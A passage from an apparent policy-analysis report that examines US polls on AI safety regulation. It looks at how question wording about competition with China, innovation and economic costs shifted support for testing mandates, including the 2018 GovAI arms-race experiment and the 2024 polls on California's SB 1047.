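The May question was closer to a true tradeoff. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritize "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" or "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public". If a voter answered "both", the interviewer pressed for a choice. Both options name a downside, but the second downside is more painful. Slower innovation may be an inconvenience, or no loss at all, whereas "risks to the public" sounds like something that would happen to the respondent. Few people want to endorse endangering the public, so the phrase may have turned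 many voters away from the innovation option.

The China argument could therefore have had an effect even though the results were identical. The Chinese threat might have attracted voters to speed in December, while the lack of any stated drawback to caution drove just as many away. Sampling error adds more uncertainty: with about 1,000 voters in each poll and support at 80%, the 95% confidence interval around a difference of zero extends about 3.5 points in each direction, before allowing for weighting. Still, if the desire to beat China were a powerful reason to hurry, we would expect more than 19% of voters to choose speed when all they had to give up was careful development. The December result is some evidence that it is not so powerful, at least among voters who have just been thinking about AI's effects at home.

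The age pattern among voters who chose caution reversed between December and May, which suggests that the wording did matter. In May, 88% of voters aged 65 or over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30 (Fox News, 2026). In December, younger voters leaned further towards caution than older ones. The May gap is too large to be explained by chance. Fox News publishes results only for groups of at least 100 voters, and even with 100 in each group, the confidence interval around the 22-point gap would run from about 11 to 33 points.

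Perhaps mentioning China made older voters less cautious. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* would fit with this, since it reports that ratings of the importance of American dominance in AI tended to rise with age. Or perhaps "protecting public interests" especially appealed to older voters, and mentioning China had no effect. The 2025 Axios Harris survey found older people more cautious on a question that didn't mention China, which is consistent with either explanation. Only a split-sample experiment could separate them, like the one researchers ran in 2018 on the idea of an arms race.

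The parties were much closer together than the age groups. In May, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. Balara describes the same direction for December. If mentioning China in the question swayed Republicans in particular, the gap between Democrats and Republicans should have been wider in December than the 6 points in May. Comparing those two gaps would test the China argument better than comparing the totals, which matched.

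Fox News also asked in May whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulations with other countries. Voters were split, with 51% for coordination and 49% for acting independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently, compared with at most four in ten Democrats. Coordination would weaken the argument that rules give rivals an advantage, because the rivals would have rules too, yet Republicans, the voters most likely to worry about unequal rules, were the least interested in it. However, the question didn't name China, and some people may have been thinking of Europe.

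### A security argument for caution

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans in late June 2024 and shared the results with TIME. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

A large majority of both parties chose safety over racing China, but the question doesn't measure how many would accept a weaker position against China for the sake of safety. The safety option described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which gave voters who fear China a good reason to choose it. Voters who find "extremely powerful AI" frightening also had a reason to reject the speed option, since they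 might not want any country to get it, including the United States. The result therefore shows only that people prefer one way of protecting the country to another.

Other answers in the poll suggest that the security argument appealed especially to Republicans. In the institute's poll, 73% of Republicans supported making it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, compared with 59% of Democrats. Voters who want to keep American AI out of Chinese hands could choose the "careful controlled approach" for that reason. This may be why the parties gave the same answer, even though Republicans were less cautious than Democrats in most of the other polls. But the sample is too small to be sure that the parties really agreed. With about 400 voters from each party, a measured gap of zero would have a margin of error of 6 points either way, which includes the 6-point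 gap that Fox News found in 2026.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, found similarly high support among Republicans when it gave a security reason. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81% of Republican voters agreed that the federal government should be able to delay the release of a new AI system that posed a serious cyber or biological threat, and 8% disagreed. This policy is more relevant than "careful development" because a testing mandate would get its force from the power to delay releases. But the question is also much easier to agree with, because in it national security experts have already determined that the system is dangerous. A testing mandate would delay every covered model during testing, including the harmless ones. ARI also did not mention China as a reason to let a model through.

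Another question in the AI Policy Institute's poll mentioned testing. Half of voters wanted the country to use its lead to stop powerful AI systems from appearing anywhere in the world, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Only 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible, outpace China and gain a decisive advantage over it. The remaining 27% chose neither.

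Testing won by more than two to one, but again the safety option didn't require voters to give up the lead. That option depended on the lead, because only a country that is ahead could hope to impose tests on the others. It also combined testing with an ambitious foreign policy. A voter who wanted Congress to require tests of American models but saw no realistic way to enforce them in China could only answer "not sure". The 50% is therefore a poor estimate of support for a domestic mandate, and could be too low as easily as too high.

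Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but also think giving the industry free rein is risky, so most want a "third way". The poll's wording may have produced some of that preference. Describing the speed option as moving "as fast as possible" makes a controlled approach look like the moderate choice, and people who know little about a subject tend to prefer moderate choices. A harder test of support would ask people to choose between a mandatory 90-day review and a short voluntary one, with China's likely gain stated beside the longer delay.

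The institute still had a good reason to include the security argument. Supporters of testing will certainly use it in a real debate, and the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would have an intelligence agency review models. When opponents claim that testing helps China, supporters can reply that untested models help China's hackers. A question that included only the opponents' national security argument would underestimate support for testing. But a pollster who includes the supporters' argument also needs to say plainly how testing might set the US back in the race with China, and the AI Policy Institute didn't.

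### When China is the cost of regulation

RMG Research attached the threat from China to the opposite answer, strict regulation. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that the survey asked 1,000 registered voters on March 9 and 10, 2026, whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or imposing strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Of those voters, 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% were not sure.

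This wording favored speed nearly as much as the AI Policy Institute's wording favored caution. Voters heard what strict regulation might lead to but not what might go wrong without it, so they had to think of risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons on their own. Even so, more of them worried about too little regulation than about too much.

| Poll | Reason given for caution | Is a loss to rivals a stated cost of caution? | Caution | Speed | Neither |
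|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, use of the lead (from TIME) | Preventing any country from building a powerful AI system | No | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Making AI safe and fair | Yes, American companies become less competitive | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Addressing risks and effects at home | No | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | None | Yes, China might become the leader | 43% | 33% | 23% |
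| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting public interests | No, only slower innovation | 80% | 19% | Under 1% |

The two Fox News polls found the highest support for caution, and neither presented losing ground to rivals as the drawback of caution. They also had almost no undecided voters, so comparing overall support exaggerates the effect of that drawback. Among people who took a side, 81% chose caution in both Fox News polls, 76% in Change Research's, 68% in the AI Policy Institute's question about the lead, and 57% in RMG Research's. The fall from 81% to 76% is modest, considering that Change Research asked voters to accept both slower innovation and weaker companies. The much larger fall to 57% came when the question named China and gave no reason to regulate, and nobody can tell which mattered more.

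RMG Research also asked about risks, not about what the government should do. A voter may believe that a Chinese lead would be worse than anything an unregulated American company might do, and still want someone to test the most powerful models. They might think testing is unlikely to make America lose the race, or is worth a small chance of losing it. So the 33% who feared strict regulation more can't all be counted as opponents of a testing mandate. A voter who fears companies more than China might still oppose a mandate because they expect regulators to do a bad job.

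Public opinion had little time to change between RMG Research's survey and Change Research's April poll, which began less than four weeks later. Yet RMG Research found that less than a majority favored regulation, while Change Research found a majority for stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. Both firms surveyed registered voters and mentioned China. Some of the difference may come from how they recruited people, but the wording is a more likely cause. Change Research asked voters which policy they preferred after stating that risk, while RMG Research asked which of two dangers was greater after describing only one.

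## Whether the China argument changes minds: the 2018 arms-race experiment and later surveys

The best evidence on whether the China argument changes minds is a randomized experiment from 2018. In it, a short article urging the United States to stay ahead of China barely affected Americans' views on military AI or on cooperating with China. No later study appears to have shown the China argument to a randomly chosen part of its sample and then compared support for AI regulation. Surveys since 2018 have found that most Americans care at least somewhat about the United States leading in AI, though the size of that majority depends heavily on the answer scale. There is little sign that caring about the lead makes people oppose testing.

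### One prompt and three articles

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the experiment for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. According to GovAI (2019), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and selected 2,000 of them to form a sample that resembled the adult population. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to search the data for a striking result.

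All respondents first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A random quarter of them, the control group, read nothing else. Each of the others also read one of three short articles, which GovAI's *Appendix B* reproduces:

- The stay-ahead article reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and to work with American companies on military systems. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
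- The war-risk article warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk's claim that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity article began with the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization and also thought that, with proper management, it could do good.

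Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation included "common safety standards", so this was the closest the experiment came to asking about AI safety rules.

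| Article | Military investment: agree | Military investment: disagree | Cooperation: agree | Cooperation: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Stay ahead | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

The stay-ahead article did not increase support for military investment. Agreement was 1.6 points lower than in the control group, which is well within sampling error. Agreement with cooperation was 2.6 points lower, a more relevant result here because it concerns the China argument's effect on support for shared safety standards. With about 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of between 3 and 4, before allowing for weighting. The article may therefore have had no effect, or it may have meaningfully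 reduced support for cooperation. Measuring the effect to within 3 points either way would have required about 2,100 people in each group.

The design also made it hard for the stay-ahead article to have an effect. The control group had just read about an arms race with China, and the military statement itself justified investment as a way to avoid falling behind. The experiment therefore compared people who had heard the China argument briefly with people who had heard it at greater length. To measure how the argument changes support for a testing mandate, a pollster needs a control group that reads nothing about China.

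### What the 27% measures

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found that the messages had little effect, and the only exception it names is the war-risk article. It says this article "decreases respondents' agreement" with military investment "by 27%", but doesn't give a unit. The figure can't be in percentage points, because agreement fell by only 3.3 points, from 49.4% to 46.1%.

The appendix makes it possible to work out the unit. The researchers scored the answers from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree", and gave people who answered "don't know" the average score of the whole sample. On this basis the control group's average was about 0.613 and the war-risk group's was about 0.446. The relative fall is

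(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 0.27, or 27%.

The 27% is the fall in the average score divided by the control group's average. It makes a small change look large because the control group's average was close to zero. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.613 and 3.446, a fall of 5%. Either way, the gap is 0.17 points on a scale that runs four points from end to end.

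Even that small effect is uncertain. A rough confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.03 to 0.30 points, or about 5% to 50% of the control group's score. The researchers also compared readers of three articles with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. GovAI applied a stricter threshold in other parts of the survey where it ran ten or thirteen tests at once. The war-risk result would probably have missed a similar threshold for six tests.

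The common-humanity article is another reason for caution, since it contained the same warning about losing control of military AI but left support for investment almost unchanged. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the different result, Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Competing and cooperating

The experiment's most useful result for the debate over testing may be one that did not depend on the articles. Across the whole sample, the correlation between answers to the statement on military investment and the statement on cooperation was −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that support for cooperation fell in perfect step as support for investment rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. At −0.05, people's views on military investment accounted for only a quarter of one percent (0.05²) of the variation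 in their views on cooperation.

In GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between support for the two policies was −0.06 in the control group, −0.03 among people who read the stay-ahead article, −0.01 for the common-humanity article and −0.12 for the war-risk article. People who read about the risk of war were slightly more inclined to treat the two policies as alternatives, but even there the link was weak. Reading the stay-ahead article did not make people more inclined to see the policies that way.

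GovAI also states that 29% of those who favored cooperation favored military investment too. That figure seems too low for a correlation so close to zero. About half of the sample agreed with each statement, so if the answers were unrelated, roughly half of those who favored cooperation would also have favored investment. The 29% looks more like the share of all respondents who agreed with both.

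The near-zero correlation may understate the conflict between the two goals. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which raises the correlation. Respondents who had never thought about the subject may also have agreed with both statements without noticing any tension. Both explanations are plausible for a question about AI and the military in 2018, when more than one in eight respondents answered "don't know" to each statement.

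Opponents of a testing mandate could fairly reply that cooperation with China differs from a mandate because common standards would slow both countries, while an American mandate would slow only one. A person could therefore want to compete with China and still accept common standards. Americans surveyed in 2018 put the chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values at 48% on average, the highest of the five issues GovAI asked about.

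The experiment's age is another limit. It ran four years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had used a capable chatbot and politicians had not yet spent years warning that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. Most importantly, neither statement was about whether the law should require companies to test their models. Someone who wants more money for military AI may not object to testing it, and armies usually test weapons before using them.

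### Later experiments

Later researchers have shown that short messages can change opinions about AI regulation, but their messages were not about competition with China. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that people who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns became more supportive of stopping AI development and of putting safety before innovation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that messages about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulating it.

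These results are a reason not to conclude too much from the weak effect of the 2018 article. If a few sentences about the environment can reduce support for regulation, a few sentences about China might too. However, the environmental messages gave people a reason to like AI, while the China argument gives them a reason to fear China having it.

*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports the closest later experiment on rivalry. Chinese internet users randomly assigned to be reminded of their country's technological conflict with the United States became more willing to share personal data. National rivalry can evidently persuade some people to give up a protection, which is how the China argument is supposed to work against AI safety rules. But privacy in China is very different from safety testing in America, where voters hear politicians argue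 both sides.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, claims that the threat of China becoming the world leader "can soften support for restrictions" on AI development. In its poll, 66% of Americans still preferred policies that limit rapid development, with little difference between Republicans (66%) and Democrats (64%). The poll had no comparison group, so that figure can't show that the threat reduced support. The Change Research poll that Swartz describes doesn't provide the missing comparison either, because both of its versions stated a drawback.

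### How much Americans value the lead

Because there is no newer experiment, people on both sides of the debate often cite surveys that ask how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate this from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven percent answered 10, and 72% answered 6 or higher. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, with 38% at 10 and 72% at 6 or higher. RAND concluded that Americans overwhelmingly agree with the White House that AI is a competition the country must win.

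Results from a survey a year later look much less dramatic. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists the full answers as 22% "extremely" important, 21% "very", 34% "somewhat", 13% "not too" and 9% "not at all".

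In Pew's survey, the share of Americans who think the lead is important is 22%, 43% or 77%, depending on which answers count as "important." The 77% is close to Gallup's 79% from 2025, but comparing Gallup's 79% with Pew's 43% could wrongly suggest that enthusiasm for the lead had collapsed. Other surveys show similar ranges.

| Survey | What respondents rated | Strongest answer only | With milder answers included |
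|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of U.S. leadership | 37% (10 out of 10) | 72% (6 or more) |
| TechNet, November 2025 | Concern that adversaries like China could be winning | 33% (very) | 69% (very or somewhat) |
| Pew, June 2026 | Importance of U.S. leadership | 22% (extremely) | 77% (at least somewhat) |

TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, told respondents that China could be winning before asking how concerning this was, but only a third were very concerned. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that 54% call "winning the AI race" very or somewhat important, well below the 77% who told Pew that leading was at least somewhat important. The word "race" may put off people who want their country to be good at AI but don't want it to hurry. The middle answers on these scales are also ambiguous. "Somewhat important" could mean that respondents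 would give up a little safety to keep the lead, or that they rarely think about the goal and were being polite.

RAND's 37% and Pew's 22% don't show a decline in concern either, because the surveys used different scales. On RAND's scale, only a 10 fully expressed a strong opinion, while Pew divided strong opinions between "extremely" and "very". The 43% of Pew respondents who chose either of those answers are arguably a better match for RAND's 37%, and by that comparison concern rose slightly. Neither comparison is reliable enough to establish a trend.

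RAND also found that, after controlling for sex, education and age, people more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want the lead so that the country can seize the technology's opportunities, and that worry about Chinese leadership comes from broader attitudes to China.

If RAND is right, opponents of a mandate have two separate arguments. "Testing will delay the benefits of AI" should work best on people familiar with AI, while "testing will help China" should work about equally well regardless of familiarity. But the evidence for this is weak. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and people enthusiastic about AI probably use it more and care more about leading in it. Worry about China could also be worry about AI even if it doesn't vary with familiarity, since someone who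 has never used a chatbot can still fear Chinese autonomous weapons.

The China argument also usually presents the United States as having a lead in AI that it could lose, but few Americans think it is ahead. In Pew's survey, 12% said the United States was more advanced in developing AI, 36% said China was, 18% thought they were level and 33% were not sure. GovAI found a similar impression in 2018, when it asked one random half of its sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. In the first group, 46% rated the research above average or best in the world, compared with 53% in the second. People who think their country is already behind may find a warning about losing the lead out of date, or they may be more alarmed by any further delay. The surveys don't show which reaction is more common.

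### Why valuing the lead is not opposition to testing

To oppose a testing mandate because of China, a person has to value the U.S. lead in AI, believe that testing would endanger it, and care more about the lead than about the harm testing might prevent. The RAND and Pew surveys measure only the first of these, and nobody has measured the other two. If half of Pew's 43% believed testing would endanger the lead, and half of those cared more about the lead than about the harm, the China argument would give about 11% of Americans a reason to oppose a mandate. Unless both shares are very high, far fewer people will oppose a mandate because of China than value the lead.

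Americans also seem comfortable with goals that politicians present as opposites. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, in which most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China. Respondents also favored slowing AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. The United States can slow down and still develop AI faster than China only if China also slows down or is already far behind, and few Americans believe that it is behind. Some respondents may hope for an agreement between the two countries. Others have probably never considered the two answers together, and these are the people a campaign about China might persuade.

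Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, in which more people supported AI guardrails than thought it important to lead China in technology. The coalition wants AI regulated, and its comparison does not show which goal people would choose if they had to. It does suggest that people who cite China to oppose guardrails are appealing to a less popular goal.

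Differences between the parties also suggest that valuing the lead is not enough to turn people against testing. If it were, Republicans should have been much less supportive than Democrats. In Pew's June survey, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican considered the lead extremely or very important, compared with 34% on the Democratic side. Yet only days earlier, Verasight had found a gap of just 4 points between the parties in support for independent review of powerful AI systems. In AP-NORC's late September survey of 2,140 adults, similar shares of both parties also gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, while their views diverged more on competition with other countries (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

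These comparisons show only that valuing the lead does not produce opposition by itself, since Verasight's question did not mention China.

Pew's results by age hint at what happens when a question mentions China. The lead was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30. If naming China makes people who value the lead less cautious, it should affect older voters most. That would explain why they were more cautious than the young in the Fox News poll of May 2026 but less cautious in the December poll that Balara describes, which named China. Other differences between the two questions could also explain it.

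## Costs to companies and consumers: the polls on California's SB 1047 and later cost questions

In 2024, 77% of Californians supported SB 1047, a bill on AI safety testing, in a poll for one of the bill's sponsors, but 28% did in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce. The sponsor's pollster described the disasters that testing might prevent and mentioned no costs. The Chamber's pollster warned of fines and lost jobs and didn't mention testing. When pollsters gave arguments from both sides, about six in ten Californians supported the bill. The warnings about costs probably reduced support, but the polls differed in too many other ways to show by how much. The pollsters also asked mostly about costs to companies and the state's economy, and hardly at all about higher prices or taxes.

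### The bill and its pollsters

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers to assess the risks of their largest models before releasing them and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and versions of them that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it targeted models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

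Nearly everyone who paid for a poll on SB 1047 had a stake in the result. In May, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned a survey of 800 likely California voters. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports that 77% of respondents supported the proposal, including 55% of all respondents who supported it strongly. Respondents heard that companies would have to test their most powerful systems before release, add safeguards if the tests revealed a catastrophic danger, and answer to the state attorney general if they failed to do so. After respondents heard more about the bill's main provisions, 82% supported it.

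Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, had YouGov put almost the same description to 1,136 registered voters across the country in September. Its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows 78% in support, 12% opposed and 10% unsure. The group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) took its headline from a follow-up question with no "not sure" option, in which 80% wanted Newsom to sign the bill and 20% wanted him to reject it. Opposition was 8 points higher than in the first question, while support was only 2 points higher. Most undecided voters seem to have opposed the bill when they had to choose, so it isn't safe to assume that undecided people lean towards regulation.

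The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation but did not sponsor the bill, polled 1,000 Californians on July 9 for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. They then read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' argument that the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of California, and do the most harm to small developers and to open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. After reading both sides, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it, and 22% were unsure.

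The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and its pollster surveyed 1,005 likely voters from August 9 to 12. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) described the bill as creating a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI models. Respondents also read that small start-ups could have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state or the country and take jobs with them. In the poll, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

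In September, AIPI agreed on its poll's wording with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute design a study together. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

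| Poll (2024) | What developers would have to do | Dangers named | Costs and drawbacks named | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Test models, add safeguards | Financial disruption, power grid shutdown, biological weapons | None | 77% | Not stated |
| AIPI, July | Test models, accept liability for catastrophes | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, burdens on small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
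| Rosenblatt, August | Obey a new state agency | None | Large fines for start-ups, companies leaving with investment and jobs | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September, national | Test models, add safeguards | Financial disruption, power grid shutdown, biological weapons | None | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Follow safety protocols, undergo audits, certify compliance | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | More concentrated power in the industry, harm to open-source AI, competition and innovation | 62% | 25% |

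### Why cost alone does not explain the gap

The best comparison with the Chamber's poll is one that AIPI ran a few days earlier, on August 4 and 5. AIPI's *Poll* reports 65% support and 25% opposition, so support was 37 points higher than in the Chamber's poll. Combining the two polls' published margins of error gives a margin of about √(4.9² + 3.1²) ≈ 5.8 points for the difference. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, and support is unlikely to have fallen that much within a week.

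That leaves the wording of the questions, but both pollsters told respondents about costs. In July, AIPI's respondents read two of the Chamber's main points, that the bill could push companies out of California and would burden small developers, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by almost three to one. The Chamber's pollster added the fines and lost jobs but left out the safety tests and the catastrophes they might prevent, so respondents had almost no reason to support the bill. Many of the 46% who opposed it may have been objecting to an unexplained bureaucracy rather than to testing AI models.

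The previous question in the Chamber's survey made this problem worse. Respondents first read that AI could bring $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs to California within five years, a very large number for a state of about 39 million people. Rosenblatt then asked how important it was for California to lead the industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important. Anyone who believed the forecast had much more to lose from a law that might drive AI companies away.

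Wiener called the Chamber's wording the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen, according to The American Prospect. A Chamber spokeswoman replied that the question used the bill's own language about financial penalties. The bill did include penalties, and when the poll was taken it still included a new state division to oversee developers, which Wiener removed on August 15. But few small start-ups could have faced those fines, given the $100 million threshold. Leaving California would not have helped a company much, since the bill applied to any developer doing business there. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes some of the wider dispute to possible misreadings of the bill's text.

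The Chamber's poll still gives a rough picture of how well opponents could do if voters heard only from them. Even then, they fell short of a majority. Voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides, so the poll Ball helped write is a better guide to how the bill would have fared.

Adding the opponents' case probably explains some of the 18-point gap between David Binder Research's 77% and AIPI's 59% in July. But AIPI also told respondents about liability, recruited them differently, and found that 22% were unsure. AIPI's own results varied a good deal too. Support rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, mainly because fewer people were undecided. Among those who took a side, it slipped from 75% to 72%. The American Prospect reports that AIPI found 70% support later in August, with a question that opened with the same sentence as July's.

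To separate the phrases, a researcher could include or omit each of them at random. With four phrases (on tests, disasters, fines and lost jobs), there would be 2⁴ = 16 versions of the question. If 1,600 people took part, only 100 would see each version, but the researcher could compare all 800 who read about fines with the 800 who did not, because the other phrases would appear equally often in both groups. With support near 50%, the margin of error for the effect of the fines would be

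1.96 × √(2 × 0.50 × 0.50 / 800) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

That would be precise enough to detect even a fairly modest effect. None of the pollsters in the table did this.

### Who moved when the arguments changed

AIPI's July survey hints that Republicans were more receptive than Democrats to the case against the bill. After asking about the whole bill, AIPI asked about eight of its elements without repeating the arguments. Sixty-seven percent supported requiring companies to test large models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, and 11% opposed it. (AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, the press release for the same survey, gives 73% for testing, apparently by mistake.)

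| July 2024 | Testing requirement: support | Testing requirement: oppose | Whole bill, with arguments: support | Whole bill, with arguments: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 9% | 71% | 10% |
| Independents | 59% | 13% | 51% | 24% |
| Republicans | 59% | 13% | 44% | 33% |

Republican opposition was 20 points higher for the whole bill than for the testing requirement, while Democratic opposition was 1 point higher. If a quarter of the respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for each Republican figure would be about 10 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

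The arguments are one possible reason. Another is that the bill contained elements Republicans liked less than testing, especially the new state division, which 23% of them opposed. No other element drew more than 17% Republican opposition, but different people may have objected to different elements, which together could account for the 33%. Respondents had also read the opponents' case before they answered about testing, so the testing question isn't a clean baseline. If the arguments still influenced those answers, the table understates the arguments' effect on support.

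Tech workers would be among the first to suffer if companies left California, yet they supported the bill slightly more than other people did. In AIPI's (2024) breakdown by group, 64% of tech workers supported it, compared with 58% of everyone else. On the testing requirement alone, however, 23% of tech workers were opposed, compared with 9% of the others. Perhaps some of them knew more about what testing would involve. The sample probably included few tech workers, so both differences could be partly due to chance.

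The poll that Ball helped to write shows a different pattern. AIPI put the dispute to the same respondents in three ways, and each time fewer of them took the supporters' side:

- In the opening question, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.
- When AIPI asked whose arguments they agreed with more, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. The opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that lawmakers should focus on current harms, and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government.
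- When AIPI named prominent people on each side and added that the bill could burden start-ups and hinder growth, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents.

The list of names is a likelier cause of the fall in support than the more concrete costs. It put two well-known Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, among the critics, and Elon Musk among the supporters. Between the second question and the third, support fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but rose from 46% to 47% among Republicans. If the burden on business had caused the fall, support should have dropped at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats.

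### Economic arguments since SB 1047

Later polls have asked about the economy mostly in general terms. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters on November 24 and 25, 2025, when Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows that 86% wanted the government to require developers to meet minimum safety standards before releasing new models, and 7% wanted developers to decide whether their own models were safe. The question didn't mention a cost for either option. Respondents had also just been asked whether they trusted AI companies and whether large technology companies had too much influence, which probably made leaving the decision to developers less attractive.

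Another pair of questions asked voters whether they worried more about too much or too little regulation of business in general and of AI. On business, 45% worried more about too much and 44% about too little. On AI, 21% worried more about too much and 68% about too little. The contrast was sharpest among Republicans, 61% of whom worried more about too much regulation of business, while 62% worried more about too little regulation of AI. At least 23% of Republicans therefore held both views. A standard argument about the burden of regulation may therefore work less well against AI safety rules than against other rules, even with people who usually agree with it.

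Demand Progress tested only one economic argument. It told respondents that Democrats objected to putting the ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill, while Republicans thought the ban would help national security and increase "innovation and growth". Overall, 48% agreed more with the Democrats and 30% with the Republicans. Republican voters sided with their own party by 44% to 32%. They had favored letting states pass their own AI laws by 47% to 41% when Demand Progress asked about it earlier without naming the parties or mentioning growth.

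Party loyalty, the mention of national security or the dispute over the defense bill could explain this reversal as easily as the promise of growth. The later question also had about 400 fewer respondents. The ban concerned which level of government should regulate AI, so a voter could support it and still want a national testing mandate.

In March 2025, about a year before its survey on losing the lead to China, Change Research found that a majority supported strict AI rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive. But voters may not care much about AI companies' profits, and they might react differently if they had to bear the cost themselves.

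### What nobody has priced

When pollsters have mentioned household costs, they have usually blamed AI itself. Tech Oversight Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) told 1,016 voters that AI data centers had raised home energy bills and used billions in taxpayer funding, then asked whether technology companies should have to pay the true cost. The group raised energy costs again in a May 2026 poll of Republican Representative Jay Obernolte's California district. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports that majorities opposed his efforts to weaken the state's AI protections and to speed up data center construction. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so its choice of costs is unsurprising. But rising electricity bills give supporters of regulation an economic argument of their own, even though testing a model for dangerous capabilities would not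 lower those bills.

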